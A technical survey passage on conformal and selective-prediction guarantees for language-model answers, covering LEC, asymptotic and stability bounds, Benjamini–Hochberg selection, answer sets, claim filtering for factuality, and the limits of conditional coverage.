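Confidence bounds are cautious, and Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, set out to keep more answers by controlling an average instead. Let S be 1 if the system accepts an answer and 0 otherwise, and let E be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. Their loss is

S(E − α).

With α = 0.15, an accepted wrong answer has a loss of 0.85, an accepted correct answer has a loss of −0.15, and a withheld answer has a loss of 0. The expected loss is the joint error (the probability that an answer is accepted and wrong) minus α times participation (the probability that an answer is accepted). Dividing by participation shows that the selective error, which is the error rate among accepted answers, is at most α exactly when the expected loss is at most zero.

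The LEC rule described earlier takes the largest threshold at which this loss, summed over the calibration set, is −1 or less. With 50 accepted answers and a 20 percent target, the rule allows up to nine errors, compared with five under the Clopper–Pearson bound.

For Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA with a 10 percent error target, LEC kept 60 percent of the correct answers and had an error of 9.9 percent. The Clopper–Pearson method kept 52 percent and had an error of 8.8 percent. These figures are means over 500 random splits of the data.

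According to LEC's theorem, the selective error is at most α for any exchangeable data, at any sample size. The earlier example with three questions contradicts this, and the following example, which is original analysis, shows that the theorem also fails for i.i.d. data. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability 0.2, independently of its score, and α is 0.15. Accepted answers are then wrong with probability 0.2 at every threshold, so a valid method would have to abstain on every question. But LEC accepts answers whenever the seven lowest calibration scores all belong to correct answers, because 7 × 0.15 is more than 1. This happens for 21 percent of calibration sets. Whenever LEC answers, its selective error is 0.2, and a larger calibration set doesn't reduce it.

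The proof is flawed because it treats the new question and the calibration questions alike at a threshold chosen from the calibration labels. Conformal risk control solves the same problem in steps 2 and 3 of its proof by using a threshold that depends on all the questions, including the new one, in the same way. This works only if the loss never falls as the threshold rises. The LEC loss doesn't meet that requirement, because it rises when the system accepts a wrong answer but falls when it accepts a correct one.

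The average errors in LEC's experiments were still just below their targets. With about 4,000 or 5,000 calibration questions and a score that ranks answers reasonably well, one question has little effect on the threshold. The experiments support LEC as an estimate under these conditions, but they can't confirm a theorem about all exchangeable data.

Wang and colleagues extend LEC to systems that pass a question to a second model when the first is too uncertain. At a 5 percent target on CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-3B alone accepted 20.3 percent of questions, and adding LLaMA-3.1-8B raised this to 33.9 percent. The two thresholds have to be set together because the second model receives only questions that the first was unsure about, so a threshold calibrated on all questions doesn't suit it. Calibrating the thresholds separately failed to keep the system's error within the target. The proof for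 two models repeats the flawed step.

### The asymptotic version

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, use the same loss but point out that it isn't monotone, so the finite-sample theorem of conformal risk control doesn't apply. They claim only that the selective error is at most α in the limit as the calibration set grows. Their theorem assumes i.i.d. questions and participation that stays above some positive level. The second condition excludes the worthless score above, for which LEC's participation shrinks towards zero as the calibration set grows.

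Their method requires the average calibration loss to be below zero by a small margin at the chosen threshold and at every lower one. This is meant to rule out thresholds that pass only because of a lucky run. Taken literally, the requirement has the same problem as COIN's formula. With a 15 percent target, the total loss has to be about −0.85 or lower, but a single accepted answer can bring it down only to −0.15, so at least six correct answers would have to tie for the lowest score. Fixing the starting point in advance would solve this too.

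Lin and Dong tested the method with LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CoQA and on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. The target error was 15 percent. The figures below are averages over the two models, and the last column gives the share of 100 random splits in which the test error exceeded the target.

| Dataset and method | Average error | Answers kept | Splits above target |
|---|---|---|---|
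| CoQA, Lin and Dong | 0.143 | 46.2% | 12.5% |
| CoQA, LEC | 0.148 | 49.5% | 25.5% |
| CoQA, Clopper–Pearson | 0.124 | 39.1% | 2.5% |
| MedMCQA, Lin and Dong | 0.138 | 58.7% | 8.0% |
| MedMCQA, LEC | 0.146 | 62.0% | 19.0% |
| MedMCQA, Clopper–Pearson | 0.118 | 51.4% | 1.5% |

The average error can therefore be below the target even when the error exceeds it in many individual splits. On CoQA, increasing the calibration set from 100 to 1,500 questions raised the share of answers the new method kept from 30.8 to 48.0 percent and reduced the share of splits in which its error exceeded the target from 26 to 12 percent.

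Two of the comparisons are hard to reconcile with the rules Lin and Dong describe, so the figures need replication. One variant drops the requirement at lower thresholds, so it differs from LEC only in requiring a total loss of about −0.85 instead of −1. A single extra correct answer can close that gap, so with 1,000 calibration questions the two should choose almost the same threshold. Yet on CoQA the variant exceeded the target in 65 percent of splits, compared with 25.5 percent for LEC.

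The other variant replaces each loss with its highest value at any lower threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved in 2022 that this restores the finite-sample guarantee for losses that aren't monotone. But a correct answer has a loss of zero at any threshold that withholds it, so under this variant accepting it can't bring its loss below zero. The total loss can't fall below zero either, so the system should never answer, but Lin and Dong report that it answered 12.8 percent of questions on CoQA and 18.9 percent on MedMCQA.

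### Finite-sample bounds from stability

A finite-sample result for exchangeable data is possible if the threshold is stable. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, analyzes the rule that takes the largest threshold with an observed error rate of at most α. Let D be the largest number of ranks by which this threshold moves when one of the n + 1 questions is left out. If there are no ties, the expected LEC loss on the new question is at most

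β = 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[D] / (n + 1).

Dividing by participation gives

selective error ≤ α + β / participation.

For example, if n = 999, α = 0.1, and D averages 3, then β is 0.0054. If the system answers 60 percent of questions, the selective error is at most 0.109. The published corollary adds β to α without dividing it by participation. This doesn't follow from the theorem, because the LEC loss measures errors as a share of all questions, not just accepted ones. (This correction is original analysis.) The division matters most when the system rarely answers. For the worthless score, β and participation both shrink as n grows, so the bound doesn't approach α.

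E[D] still depends on the unknown distribution, so Angelopoulos estimates β by repeatedly resampling the calibration set and lowers the target error rate by that estimate, but leaves a guarantee for the estimate to future work. In a test on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the target accuracy was 90 percent, n was 1,000 and the estimate of β was 0.006. Accuracy among accepted predictions was just under 90 percent without the correction and slightly above 90 percent with it. *Learn then Test*, at 90 percent confidence, was more conservative than either, and its threshold varied more.

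Another approach restricts the threshold to one of K candidates. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) proves that, with n calibration questions, the expected loss then exceeds its target by an amount of order √(log K / n). For 100 thresholds and 1,000 calibration questions, this amount is about 0.07, before any constant factor. That is large next to a target of 0.05 or 0.10, so the result is more useful with larger calibration sets.

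### Conformal selection for a batch

All the methods so far fix a threshold before the new questions arrive. Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès (2023), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, choose from a whole batch of new cases at once. For language models, the method tests for each new answer the hypothesis that it is wrong. The p-value is

p = (1 + the number of wrong calibration answers with scores at or below the new score) / (n + 1).

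A small p-value means that few wrong calibration answers had such a low score. This p-value uses the correctness labels, unlike the p-value for participation. By the rank argument, the probability that a new answer is wrong and has a p-value of at most α is at most α. Accepting each answer with p ≤ α therefore controls the joint error, and conformal risk control uses the same rule.

Jin and Candès use a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced in 1995 to control errors among the accepted answers. They sort the p-values of the b new answers from lowest to highest, find the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most αr/b, and accept the r answers with the lowest p-values. If no such r exists, they accept none.

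Suppose that n = 99, α = 0.2 and the batch has five answers:

| Answer | Wrong calibration answers at or below its score | p-value | Limit αr/b | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | Yes |
| B | 3 | 0.04 | 0.08 | Yes |
| C | 12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | Yes |
| D | 14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | Yes |
| E | 30 | 0.31 | 0.20 | No |

C's p-value is above its own limit, but the procedure accepts C because D's p-value is within the limit for four answers. If D's p-value were 0.17, the procedure would accept only A and B, so whether a user sees C can depend on the answer to someone else's question.

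The guarantee that the false discovery rate (FDR) is at most α requires the uncertainty-correctness pairs from the calibration set and the batch to be jointly exchangeable. To simplify the calculation, suppose the threshold is fixed. Let w be the number of wrong calibration answers with uncertainty at or below the threshold, and let V be the number of wrong answers among the r accepted from the batch.

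1. The Benjamini–Hochberg condition says that b(w + 1)/(n + 1) is at most αr. The left side estimates how many wrong answers the batch contributes.
2. Consider one new question together with the n calibration questions. If W of these n + 1 questions have wrong answers at or below the threshold, the new question is one of them with probability W/(n + 1). When it is, w + 1 = W. Its average contribution to V/(w + 1) is therefore at most 1/(n + 1).
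3. Adding up over the batch, the average of V/(w + 1) is at most b/(n + 1).
4. By step 1, V/r is at most α · [(n + 1)/b] · V/(w + 1), so its average is at most α.

The procedure chooses its threshold from the data, which takes a longer argument, but Jin and Candès show that the same limit holds.

FDR differs from selective error because it gives every batch equal weight and counts a batch with no accepted answers as zero. Suppose the system accepts nothing from nine batches out of ten, and one wrong answer from the tenth. The FDR is 10 percent, but the selective error is 100 percent because every answer a user sees is wrong. For a batch of one question, FDR is the joint error. FDR can also be higher than selective error. If half of all batches yield one wrong answer and the other half yield nine correct ones, the FDR is 50 percent and the selective error is 10 percent. The two are close when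 every batch yields many accepted answers. Papers on language models, including COIN, often use "FDR" for selective error.

### Conformal Alignment and the comparison with COIN

Yu Gui, Ying Jin and Zhimei Ren (2024) brought this approach to language models in *Conformal Alignment*. They train a model on separate labelled data to predict whether the evaluator would accept an answer. They then use its predictions as the scores for computing the p-values and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg step.

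Wang and colleagues object that this method compares each new answer with the whole calibration set. This should take little computation compared with generating the answer, because the system can sort the scores of the wrong calibration answers once and then look up each new score in the sorted list. Having to collect a batch before releasing any answers is a bigger obstacle for a chatbot.

In the COIN paper's experiments on CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-14B and a 15 percent error target, COIN kept 85 percent of the correct answers, 36 percentage points more than Conformal Alignment. On TriviaQA, the gap reached 40 points at a 19 percent target.

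However, the scoring favours COIN. Wang and colleagues recorded the share of correct answers retained as zero in any trial where the test error exceeded the target. Conformal Alignment guarantees only that the error averaged over batches is within the target, so it can exceed the target in about half of all trials without violating this guarantee. A method that kept 85 percent of correct answers in every trial but exceeded the target in 42 percent of them would score only 49 percent.

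The same scoring may explain an odd result within COIN. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA with a 25 percent target, the Hoeffding version scored 92 percent and the Clopper–Pearson version 79 percent. On the same data, the Hoeffding bound is never lower than the Clopper–Pearson bound, so the Hoeffding version can't accept more answers. But it leaves a larger margin below the target, so fewer of its trials should be set to zero. A fairer comparison would report retention and the frequency of violations separately, as Lin and Dong do for the methods they test.

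The table below lists each method with the guarantee that its premises support.

| Method | Guarantee | Premises | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control (Angelopoulos and colleagues) | Joint error at most α, on average over calibration sets | Exchangeable pairs; a bounded loss that never falls as the threshold rises | One threshold |
| COIN's Clopper–Pearson bound (Wang and colleagues), with fixed-sequence testing | Selective error at most α, for at least a share 1 − δ of calibration sets | I.i.d. questions; thresholds and their order fixed in advance | One threshold, or abstention from every question |
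| LEC (Wang and colleagues) | None at a finite sample size; the published claim of selective error at most α fails | Claimed for exchangeable pairs | One threshold, or abstention from every question |
| Asymptotic version of LEC (Lin and Dong) | Selective error at most α in the limit | I.i.d. questions; participation stays above a positive level | One threshold, or abstention from every question |
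| Stability bound (Angelopoulos) | Selective error at most α + β/participation, on average over calibration sets | Exchangeable pairs without ties; a known limit on how far one question moves the threshold | One threshold |
| Conformal selection and Conformal Alignment | FDR of the batch at most α | Exchangeable pairs across the calibration set and the batch; a score fitted on separate data | A list of accepted answers |

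## Guarantees for sets of answers and for filtered claims

Instead of simply giving or withholding an uncertain answer, a system can show several candidate answers or give a long answer with the doubtful claims deleted. The rank argument applies to both kinds of output once we reduce each prompt to a single number.

### Sets of sampled answers

Suppose the model samples several answers to each prompt, and each answer has an uncertainty score. The system returns the set of answers with scores at or below τ. The aim is for this set to contain at least one answer that the evaluator accepts, with probability at least 1 − α.

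Let R be the lowest score among a prompt's acceptable answers. The set contains an acceptable answer exactly when R is at or below τ. Suppose four sampled answers have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and only the second and fourth are acceptable. Then R is 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 returns one wrong answer, and a threshold of 0.6 returns an acceptable answer along with two wrong ones.

If every prompt goes through the same process, the transfer lemma makes the values of R exchangeable, so the developer can apply the quantile rule to them. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, τ is the 90th smallest R.

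*ConU* sets its threshold in nearly this way. Its uncertainty score for an answer is low when many other samples have the same or a similar meaning. Instead of R, it uses the score of the acceptable answer most similar to the reference answer. This score is never lower than R, so the guarantee still holds, though the sets may be larger than necessary. Wang and colleagues tested seven models on four datasets with ten samples per question and α = 0.1. The sets contained an acceptable answer for 90.2 to 100 percent of questions, and their average size ranged from 1.03 to 4.28 answers.

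### Deciding when to stop sampling

An earlier method also decides how many answers to sample. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set one answer at a time:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Reject it if the model gives it too low a probability, or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise, add it to the set.
3. Stop if a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples. Otherwise, return to step 1.

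In the simplest version, the system rejects no samples and takes the same number for every prompt. The score for each calibration prompt is then the position of its first acceptable sample. If the 90th smallest of 99 positions is 7, seven samples are enough for 90 percent coverage.

A single quantile can't set the full method's three thresholds (for quality, similarity and confidence), so Quach and colleagues use *Learn then Test*. For each combination of thresholds, they count the misses, which are calibration prompts whose sets contain no acceptable answer. With 100 prompts, a 10 percent limit on misses and 95 percent confidence, a combination passes if it has at most four misses. They use part of the calibration data to rank the promising combinations and the rest to test them in that order.

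The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. It requires i.i.d. prompts, so, as Quach and colleagues note, it does not cover conversations in which successive prompts depend on one another. In tests on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA questions, the average miss rate never exceeded the target. On TriviaQA, sets built using confidence scores based on the model's probabilities were, on average, less than half as large as sets built by taking a fixed number of samples.

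They also prove that the guarantee still holds when the evaluator is strict. Suppose the evaluator used in calibration accepts only exact matches with the reference answer, and a person would accept all of those and some paraphrases. The sets then contain an answer that person would accept at least as often as the guarantee requires.

### The feasibility limit

A set can contain only answers that the model sampled. If the model samples no acceptable answer for 20 percent of prompts, even including every sample in the set gives only 80 percent coverage, so no threshold can reach 90 percent.

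The quantile rule does not prevent this failure. A prompt with no acceptable sample has an infinite R. If 20 of 99 calibration prompts are like this, the 90th smallest R is infinite, and the system returns every sample. By the rank argument, the new R is still at or below τ with probability at least 0.9, but when the new R is infinite, the set contains no acceptable answer.

Xu and colleagues describe the same limit, and *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls it the "matchability ceiling". For Quach and colleagues' method, the lowest achievable miss rate is the rate at which all 20 samples are unacceptable. If the target is lower, the method should find no valid combination of thresholds.

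*ConU* avoids infinite scores by requiring every calibration prompt to have an acceptable sample, so its guarantee covers only new prompts that also have one.

Wang and colleagues defend the requirement with an exchangeability argument. All N calibration prompts have an acceptable sample, so they conclude that the new prompt lacks one with probability at most 1/(N + 1). Filtering the calibration prompts undermines this argument, because the new prompt has not passed the filter and so is not exchangeable with the prompts that remain. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 prompts and drops the 200 that have no acceptable sample. The argument would put the probability that a new prompt lacks one at no more than 1/801, or about 0.1 percent, when it is about 20 percent.

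*MiRD* (2026) includes these failures in the total risk, which it splits into two parts. It first bounds the probability that the model samples no acceptable answer, then limits how often the threshold removes every acceptable answer when at least one was sampled. If the first probability is 5 percent and the target is 90 percent coverage, the threshold may remove every acceptable answer for about 5.3 percent of the remaining prompts, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.10.

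### A minimum risk level

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, calculate from the calibration set which targets are achievable. Their minimum risk level is

α_min = (number of calibration prompts with no acceptable sample) / (n + 1).

With 20 such prompts out of 99, α_min is 0.20. Under the theorem, coverage is at least 1 − α for any α at or above α_min. The threshold comes from conformal risk control, which suits this problem because enlarging a set never removes an acceptable answer.

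However, conformal risk control adds one to the number of misses to account for the new prompt. In the example, α must therefore be at least 21/100, so no threshold qualifies at α = 0.20. The difference is negligible in Li and colleagues' experiments, which used about 2,000 calibration questions per dataset.

A more important limitation is that α_min only estimates how often the model samples no acceptable answer. (This point and the repair below are original analysis.) Suppose the true rate is 22 percent, the prompts are independent, and α is 0.21. More than a third of calibration sets with 99 prompts will contain 20 or fewer prompts with no acceptable sample, so the target will appear feasible even though no set of sampled answers can meet it. The guarantee does hold on average if we count the loss as zero whenever no threshold passes, for example because the developer then returns no sets.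 As with joint error, some of the apparent success would come from cases where the user gets no answer.

Li and colleagues tested five models on six datasets, with 20 samples per question and 100 random splits. Coverage usually fell short of the target when α was below α_min and was close to the target or higher when α was above α_min. Taking more samples lowered α_min, but each extra sample helped less than the one before. Cutting the share of TriviaQA used for calibration from 50 to 10 percent had little effect on coverage or set size.

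### A label for everything else

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) makes every coverage target achievable by adding a label called "Everything Else", which stands for all the answers the model did not sample. A set counts as covering the correct answer if it contains either that answer or this label. Including the label guarantees coverage but gives the user almost no information, so the method is designed to use it as rarely as possible.

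To decide which prompts need the label, they estimate the *missing mass*, the probability that the correct answer is one the model has not sampled yet. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of answers that appear exactly once, divided by the number of samples. If ten samples contain one answer five times, another twice and three others once each, the estimate is 3/10. If all ten agree, it is zero.

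A sampled answer's score is one minus its estimated probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. The label's score is two minus the estimated missing mass, so it lies between 1 and 2. Each calibration prompt again gives one number, which is the correct answer's score if the model sampled that answer and the label's score otherwise.

Suppose the model did not sample the correct answer for 20 of 99 calibration prompts. The other 79 prompts have the lowest scores, so τ, the 90th smallest score, is the 11th lowest of the 20 label scores. The system adds the label to the set for any prompt whose estimated missing mass is at least 2 − τ. Coverage reaches 90 percent because including the label counts as coverage for some of the prompts with no correct sample. If the missing mass were poorly estimated, the guarantee would still hold, but the label would appear in more sets than necessary.

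The method also uses the number of answers that appear exactly twice to estimate how much one more sample would reduce the missing mass. It stops sampling when this estimate falls below a cut-off, which the developer sets on separate data to keep the average number of samples within a budget.

Noorani and colleagues compared their method with *Conformal Language Modeling* and a variant of it called SCOPE-Gen, using the same average number of samples. The table gives the share of sets that contained the label:

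| Task and target coverage | *Conformal Language Modeling* | SCOPE-Gen | Missing-mass method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes, 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| GSM8K, 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Date understanding, 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

Each dataset had only 250 or 300 prompts, and the 16 percent for GSM8K had a standard deviation of 14 points across random splits. The two older methods were also at a disadvantage because they were designed without the label, and Noorani and colleagues had to add it.

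A set with the label can't miss, so all misses are among the sets without it. On GSM8K, the missing-mass method had 95 percent coverage and 84 percent of its sets lacked the label, so about 6 percent of those sets missed (5/84). *Conformal Language Modeling* had 93 percent coverage, but only 30 percent of its sets lacked the label, so about 23 percent of those missed (7/30).

### Filtering the claims in a response

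A long response can contain both true and false claims, so withholding all of it may discard useful information. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split a response into claims, score each one, delete those whose scores fail a threshold, and merge the rest into a new response. The aim is that, with probability at least 1 − α, the new response contains no false claims.

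Suppose a model writes a short biography of Marie Curie with five claims:

| Claim | Uncertainty score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw. | 0.05 | Yes |
| She won two Nobel Prizes. | 0.10 | Yes |
| She discovered polonium with her husband. | 0.20 | Yes |
| She moved to Paris in 1889. | 0.35 | No (1891) |
| She died in 1934. | 0.50 | Yes |

A threshold of 0.25 keeps the first three claims, which are all true. A threshold of 0.40 also keeps the false claim, which gives the wrong date for Paris. The claim about her death is true, but any threshold that keeps it also keeps the false one.

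The per-response score V is the lowest uncertainty score among the false claims, or infinity if there are none. Here, V is 0.35. At least one false claim survives exactly when τ is at or above V. Mohri and Hashimoto use confidence scores, so their inequalities are reversed. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), which lets the threshold vary by prompt, uses uncertainty scores, as this section does.

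A high V is good, so the threshold τ has to be below most of the calibration values. The rule for joint error applies here, with V in place of the scores of wrong answers. τ is just below the k-th smallest V, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. The probability that a false claim survives in the new response is then at most α.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on biographies, Natural Questions and the MATH set of mathematics problems. GPT-4 wrote the responses, split them into claims and merged the claims that survived. For each dataset, Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims in 50 responses by hand, counting subjective claims as supported and unverifiable ones as unsupported. Their best practical score was based on how many of five newly sampled responses repeated a claim.

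For biographies, the filter raised the share of responses with no unsupported claims from about 25 to 80 percent by deleting about half of the claims. For Natural Questions, it raised the share by about 15 points by deleting a quarter of the claims, and for MATH it achieved a similar increase by deleting a tenth. With only 25 responses for calibration in each random split, the measured share had a standard deviation of about nine points.

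A filtered response can be free of false claims and still fail to answer the question. In one MATH example, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary unit i and got one of them wrong, which made its total wrong too. The filter kept correct steps for the other two powers and removed the wrong total, but it could not supply the right one.

The guarantee also assumes that merging neither adds nor removes claims. If the model that merges the claims introduces a new error, the guarantee does not cover it. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list of claims beside the merged text so that users can check it.

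### Whole responses and single claims

The guarantee covers whole responses because V is one number per response. The claims are not exchangeable, as the earlier example of long and short responses showed. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) describes the goal of filtering as making each statement correct at a chosen level, such as 85 percent, but the guarantee is for the probability that all the surviving claims in a response are correct.

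The share of false claims can be much higher or lower than α. Suppose that after filtering, 90 of 100 responses have two true claims each, and the other ten have 20 false claims each. The responses meet a 90 percent target, but 53 percent of the claims (200 of 380) are false. If instead every response has ten claims, and ten of the responses have one false claim each, only 1 percent of the claims are false.

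Mohri and Hashimoto also prove a guarantee that a chosen share of the surviving claims in a response, such as four out of five, will be true. In their experiments, this weaker requirement let the filter keep only slightly more claims.

### Why an empty response counts as correct

If τ is below the score of every claim, the filter deletes the whole response. The method counts an empty response as correct because it contains no false claims.

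If empty responses counted as failures, filtering would have a feasibility limit like the one for sets. Suppose the claim with the lowest uncertainty score is false in 30 percent of responses. Any threshold that keeps part of such a response also keeps the false claim, so no threshold could succeed for more than 70 percent of prompts. Counting empty responses as correct removes the limit, as the "Everything Else" label does for sets, but some responses will then be empty and of no use to the user.

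Recent tests on systems that retrieve documents before answering show how often filtering can remove every claim. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), with a 95 percent target, only 17 percent of GPT-6 Luna's responses on Natural Questions had any claims left. Of those, 89 percent were fully supported, compared with 65 percent of responses before filtering. Counting the empty responses, about 98 percent of all responses met the criterion, so the system exceeded its target overall but missed it on the responses that a user could read. The highest share of non-empty responses in any setting was 60 percent, for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

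*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers questions that require several rounds of retrieval. It reports two cases in which only 78 and 72 percent of non-empty responses were fully supported. It recommends reporting the overall result together with the share of empty responses and the share of claims kept.

### The same 90 percent for different outputs

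At a nominal 90 percent, at least 900 out of 1,000 prompts should succeed on average, but success depends on the type of output:

| Output | What counts as success | What the user still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| One answer or an abstention, with joint error of at most 10% | A correct answer or an abstention | How likely a given answer is to be correct |
| Set of sampled answers | At least one acceptable answer in the set | Which answer is acceptable |
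| Set that may include "Everything Else" | The correct answer or the label in the set | Which answer is correct, or what the answer is if only the label covers it |
| Filtered response | No false claims left | How likely a non-empty response is to be free of false claims, and what true information the filter deleted |

A guarantee of 90 percent coverage applies to the whole set, so a single answer picked from it may be correct less often. For LLaMA-2-7B on MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, *ConU* reported 100 percent coverage at α = 0.1, with an average of 4.28 answers per set. When Wang and colleagues picked the least uncertain answer from each set, 41 percent were correct, compared with 38 percent of the model's original answers.

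An empty set counts as a failure because it contains no acceptable answer, but an empty filtered response counts as a success because it contains no false claims. If 900 of 1,000 sets contain an acceptable answer and 50 are empty, coverage among the non-empty sets is 900/950, or about 95 percent. A user who sees a non-empty set can expect at least the nominal coverage on average. If 900 of 1,000 filtered responses have no false claims but 600 of those are empty, only 300 of the 400 non-empty responses, or 75 percent, are free of false claims, so a user who sees a non-empty response can't rely on the nominal 90 percent.

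## What the stated probability averages over

A threshold can have a valid 90 percent guarantee and still succeed less often than that for one developer's calibration set or for one kind of question. What the 90 percent means depends on what is held fixed and what is averaged over:

- A *marginal* guarantee averages over both the draw of the calibration set and the new prompt.
- A *calibration-conditional* guarantee holds the calibration set fixed and averages over new prompts.
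- A *prompt-conditional* guarantee holds the new prompt fixed. A weaker version holds only its group fixed, such as medical questions.

The rank argument gives only the marginal guarantee. Suppose someone shuffles a benchmark of 100 questions with different scores, calibrates on the first 99 and treats the last as new. With α = 0.1, the system answers the new question in 90 percent of shuffles. But the 99 calibration questions determine which question is left, so the probability of an answer given the calibration set is either 0 or 1. The same is true given the new question, because the system never answers the ten questions with the highest scores and always answers the other 90.

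### The calibration set in hand

A developer usually calibrates once and then uses the threshold for many questions. If an unlucky calibration set gives a participation of 0.85, later questions won't bring the average back to 0.90.

For i.i.d. questions with continuous scores, we can work out exactly how much participation varies between calibration sets:

1. Let F(u) be the probability that a new score is at or below u. Given the calibration set, participation is F(τ).
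2. The values F(U₁), …, F(Uₙ) are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
3. τ is the k-th smallest calibration score, so F(τ) is the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. Its distribution is Beta(k, n + 1 − k), which has mean k/(n + 1).

For n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90, so participation follows Beta(90, 10). Its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1/101), or about 0.03. It is below 0.90 for 46 percent of calibration sets. The table shows the effect of n, with α = 0.1 throughout:

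| n | Distribution of participation | Standard deviation | Level exceeded by 95% of calibration sets | Smallest k that gives at least 0.90 for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Beta(9, 1) | 0.090 | 0.717 | None |
| 99 | Beta(90, 10) | 0.030 | 0.847 | 95 |
| 999 | Beta(900, 100) | 0.009 | 0.884 | 915 |
| 9,999 | Beta(9,000, 1,000) | 0.003 | 0.895 | 9,049 |

A developer who wants more certainty can enlarge the calibration set. Under the usual rule, about 650 examples are enough for coverage of at least 0.88 with 95 percent certainty, and about 2,500 are enough for 0.89. Halving the shortfall from the 0.90 target takes roughly four times as many examples.

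The developer could instead raise the threshold, as in the last column. With 99 examples, the threshold would be the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, and participation would average 0.95. With 999 examples, the average would be only 0.915. This approach needs at least 29 examples, because with 28, even the highest score gives participation below 0.90 with probability 0.9²⁸, or 0.052.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the exact condition in terms of the binomial distribution, along with a simpler bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate exceeds its target by no more than √(log(1/δ)/(2n)). For n = 999 and δ = 0.05, this bound allows an excess of 0.039, while the exact value is 0.016. Both results are for split conformal prediction. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) reported that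 no comparable finite-sample results were known for other distribution-free methods.

The same calculation applies to other guarantees. For retention, the number of correct calibration answers, c, replaces n. Under the joint error rule with n = 99 and α = 0.05, the joint error follows Beta(5, 95) if the model makes enough mistakes. It then exceeds 0.08 for about 9 percent of calibration sets. The Clopper–Pearson bound already accounts for variation between calibration sets because it is calibration-conditional.

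The Beta distribution requires i.i.d. questions. The questions in the shuffled benchmark above were exchangeable, but coverage given the calibration set was either 0 or 1.

### Easy and hard prompts

A larger calibration set doesn't correct differences between groups of prompts. Suppose a system returns sets of sampled answers, and 80 percent of its prompts are easy and 20 percent are hard. Let R be the lowest uncertainty score among a prompt's acceptable answers, distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.4 for easy prompts and between 0 and 0.65 for hard ones.

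With a very large calibration set, the 90 percent rule gives τ = 0.39. Coverage is the probability that R is at or below τ. For easy prompts it is 0.39/0.4, or 97.5 percent. For hard prompts it is 0.39/0.65, or 60 percent, so someone who asks only hard questions gets an acceptable answer 60 percent of the time. The average over all prompts is 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.90.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in medicine. A doctor's predictions could be right for 95 percent of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

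Using a useful score should result in more withheld answers to hard questions, so unequal participation is not a problem in itself. The differences that matter to users are in coverage, retention and error rates.

### Why an exact guarantee for every prompt is impossible

Ideally, coverage would be at least 90 percent for each prompt, whatever the distribution of the data. Vovk, building on work by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can provide this when individual prompts have probability zero, as they do if their features vary continuously. For numerical predictions, such a method would produce intervals of infinite expected length. For a choice among labels, it would have to include every label in the set with probability at least 90 percent, even obviously wrong ones.

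The calibration set almost never contains a given rare prompt, so it can't rule out any answer to that prompt. Text prompts are discrete, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but a version of Vovk's argument covers any rare prompt. For example, a multiple-choice question with four options might make up one in a million prompts, and the calibration set might contain 1,000 prompts.

1. Imagine a second world in which the correct answer to this question is B and everything else is the same. A method with the guarantee must include B in its set with probability at least 0.9 there.
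2. The two worlds produce different calibration data only if the question appears in the calibration set, which has probability at most 0.001. In the actual world, the method must therefore include B with probability at least 0.899.
3. The same is true of A, C and D, so the set contains at least 3.596 of the four options on average.

A similar limit applies to confidence statements about single answers. The probability that the answer to a prompt is correct is the conditional mean of the correctness label given that prompt. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites impossibility results for estimating a conditional mean without assumptions about the distribution.

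Barber and colleagues considered requiring coverage only for groups above a certain size. If every group that makes up at least 20 percent of prompts must have 90 percent coverage, a marginal guarantee of 98 percent is enough. Even if all the misses were in one such group, its miss rate would be at most 0.02/0.2, or 10 percent. But the higher guarantee makes the sets much larger, and they proved that, for continuous features, essentially no method can do better, because the requirement covers every possible group of sufficient size, including one made up of the prompts on which the method fails.

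Useful guarantees are possible for a limited collection of groups, such as neighbourhoods of prompts within some distance of a given prompt. How limited the collection must be depends on the number of examples. A developer might represent each prompt by 768 numbers, treat these as continuous, and want a guarantee that holds for any exchangeable data. The results of Barber and colleagues imply that 383 examples would then be too few to improve on the 98 percent approach for all such neighbourhoods.

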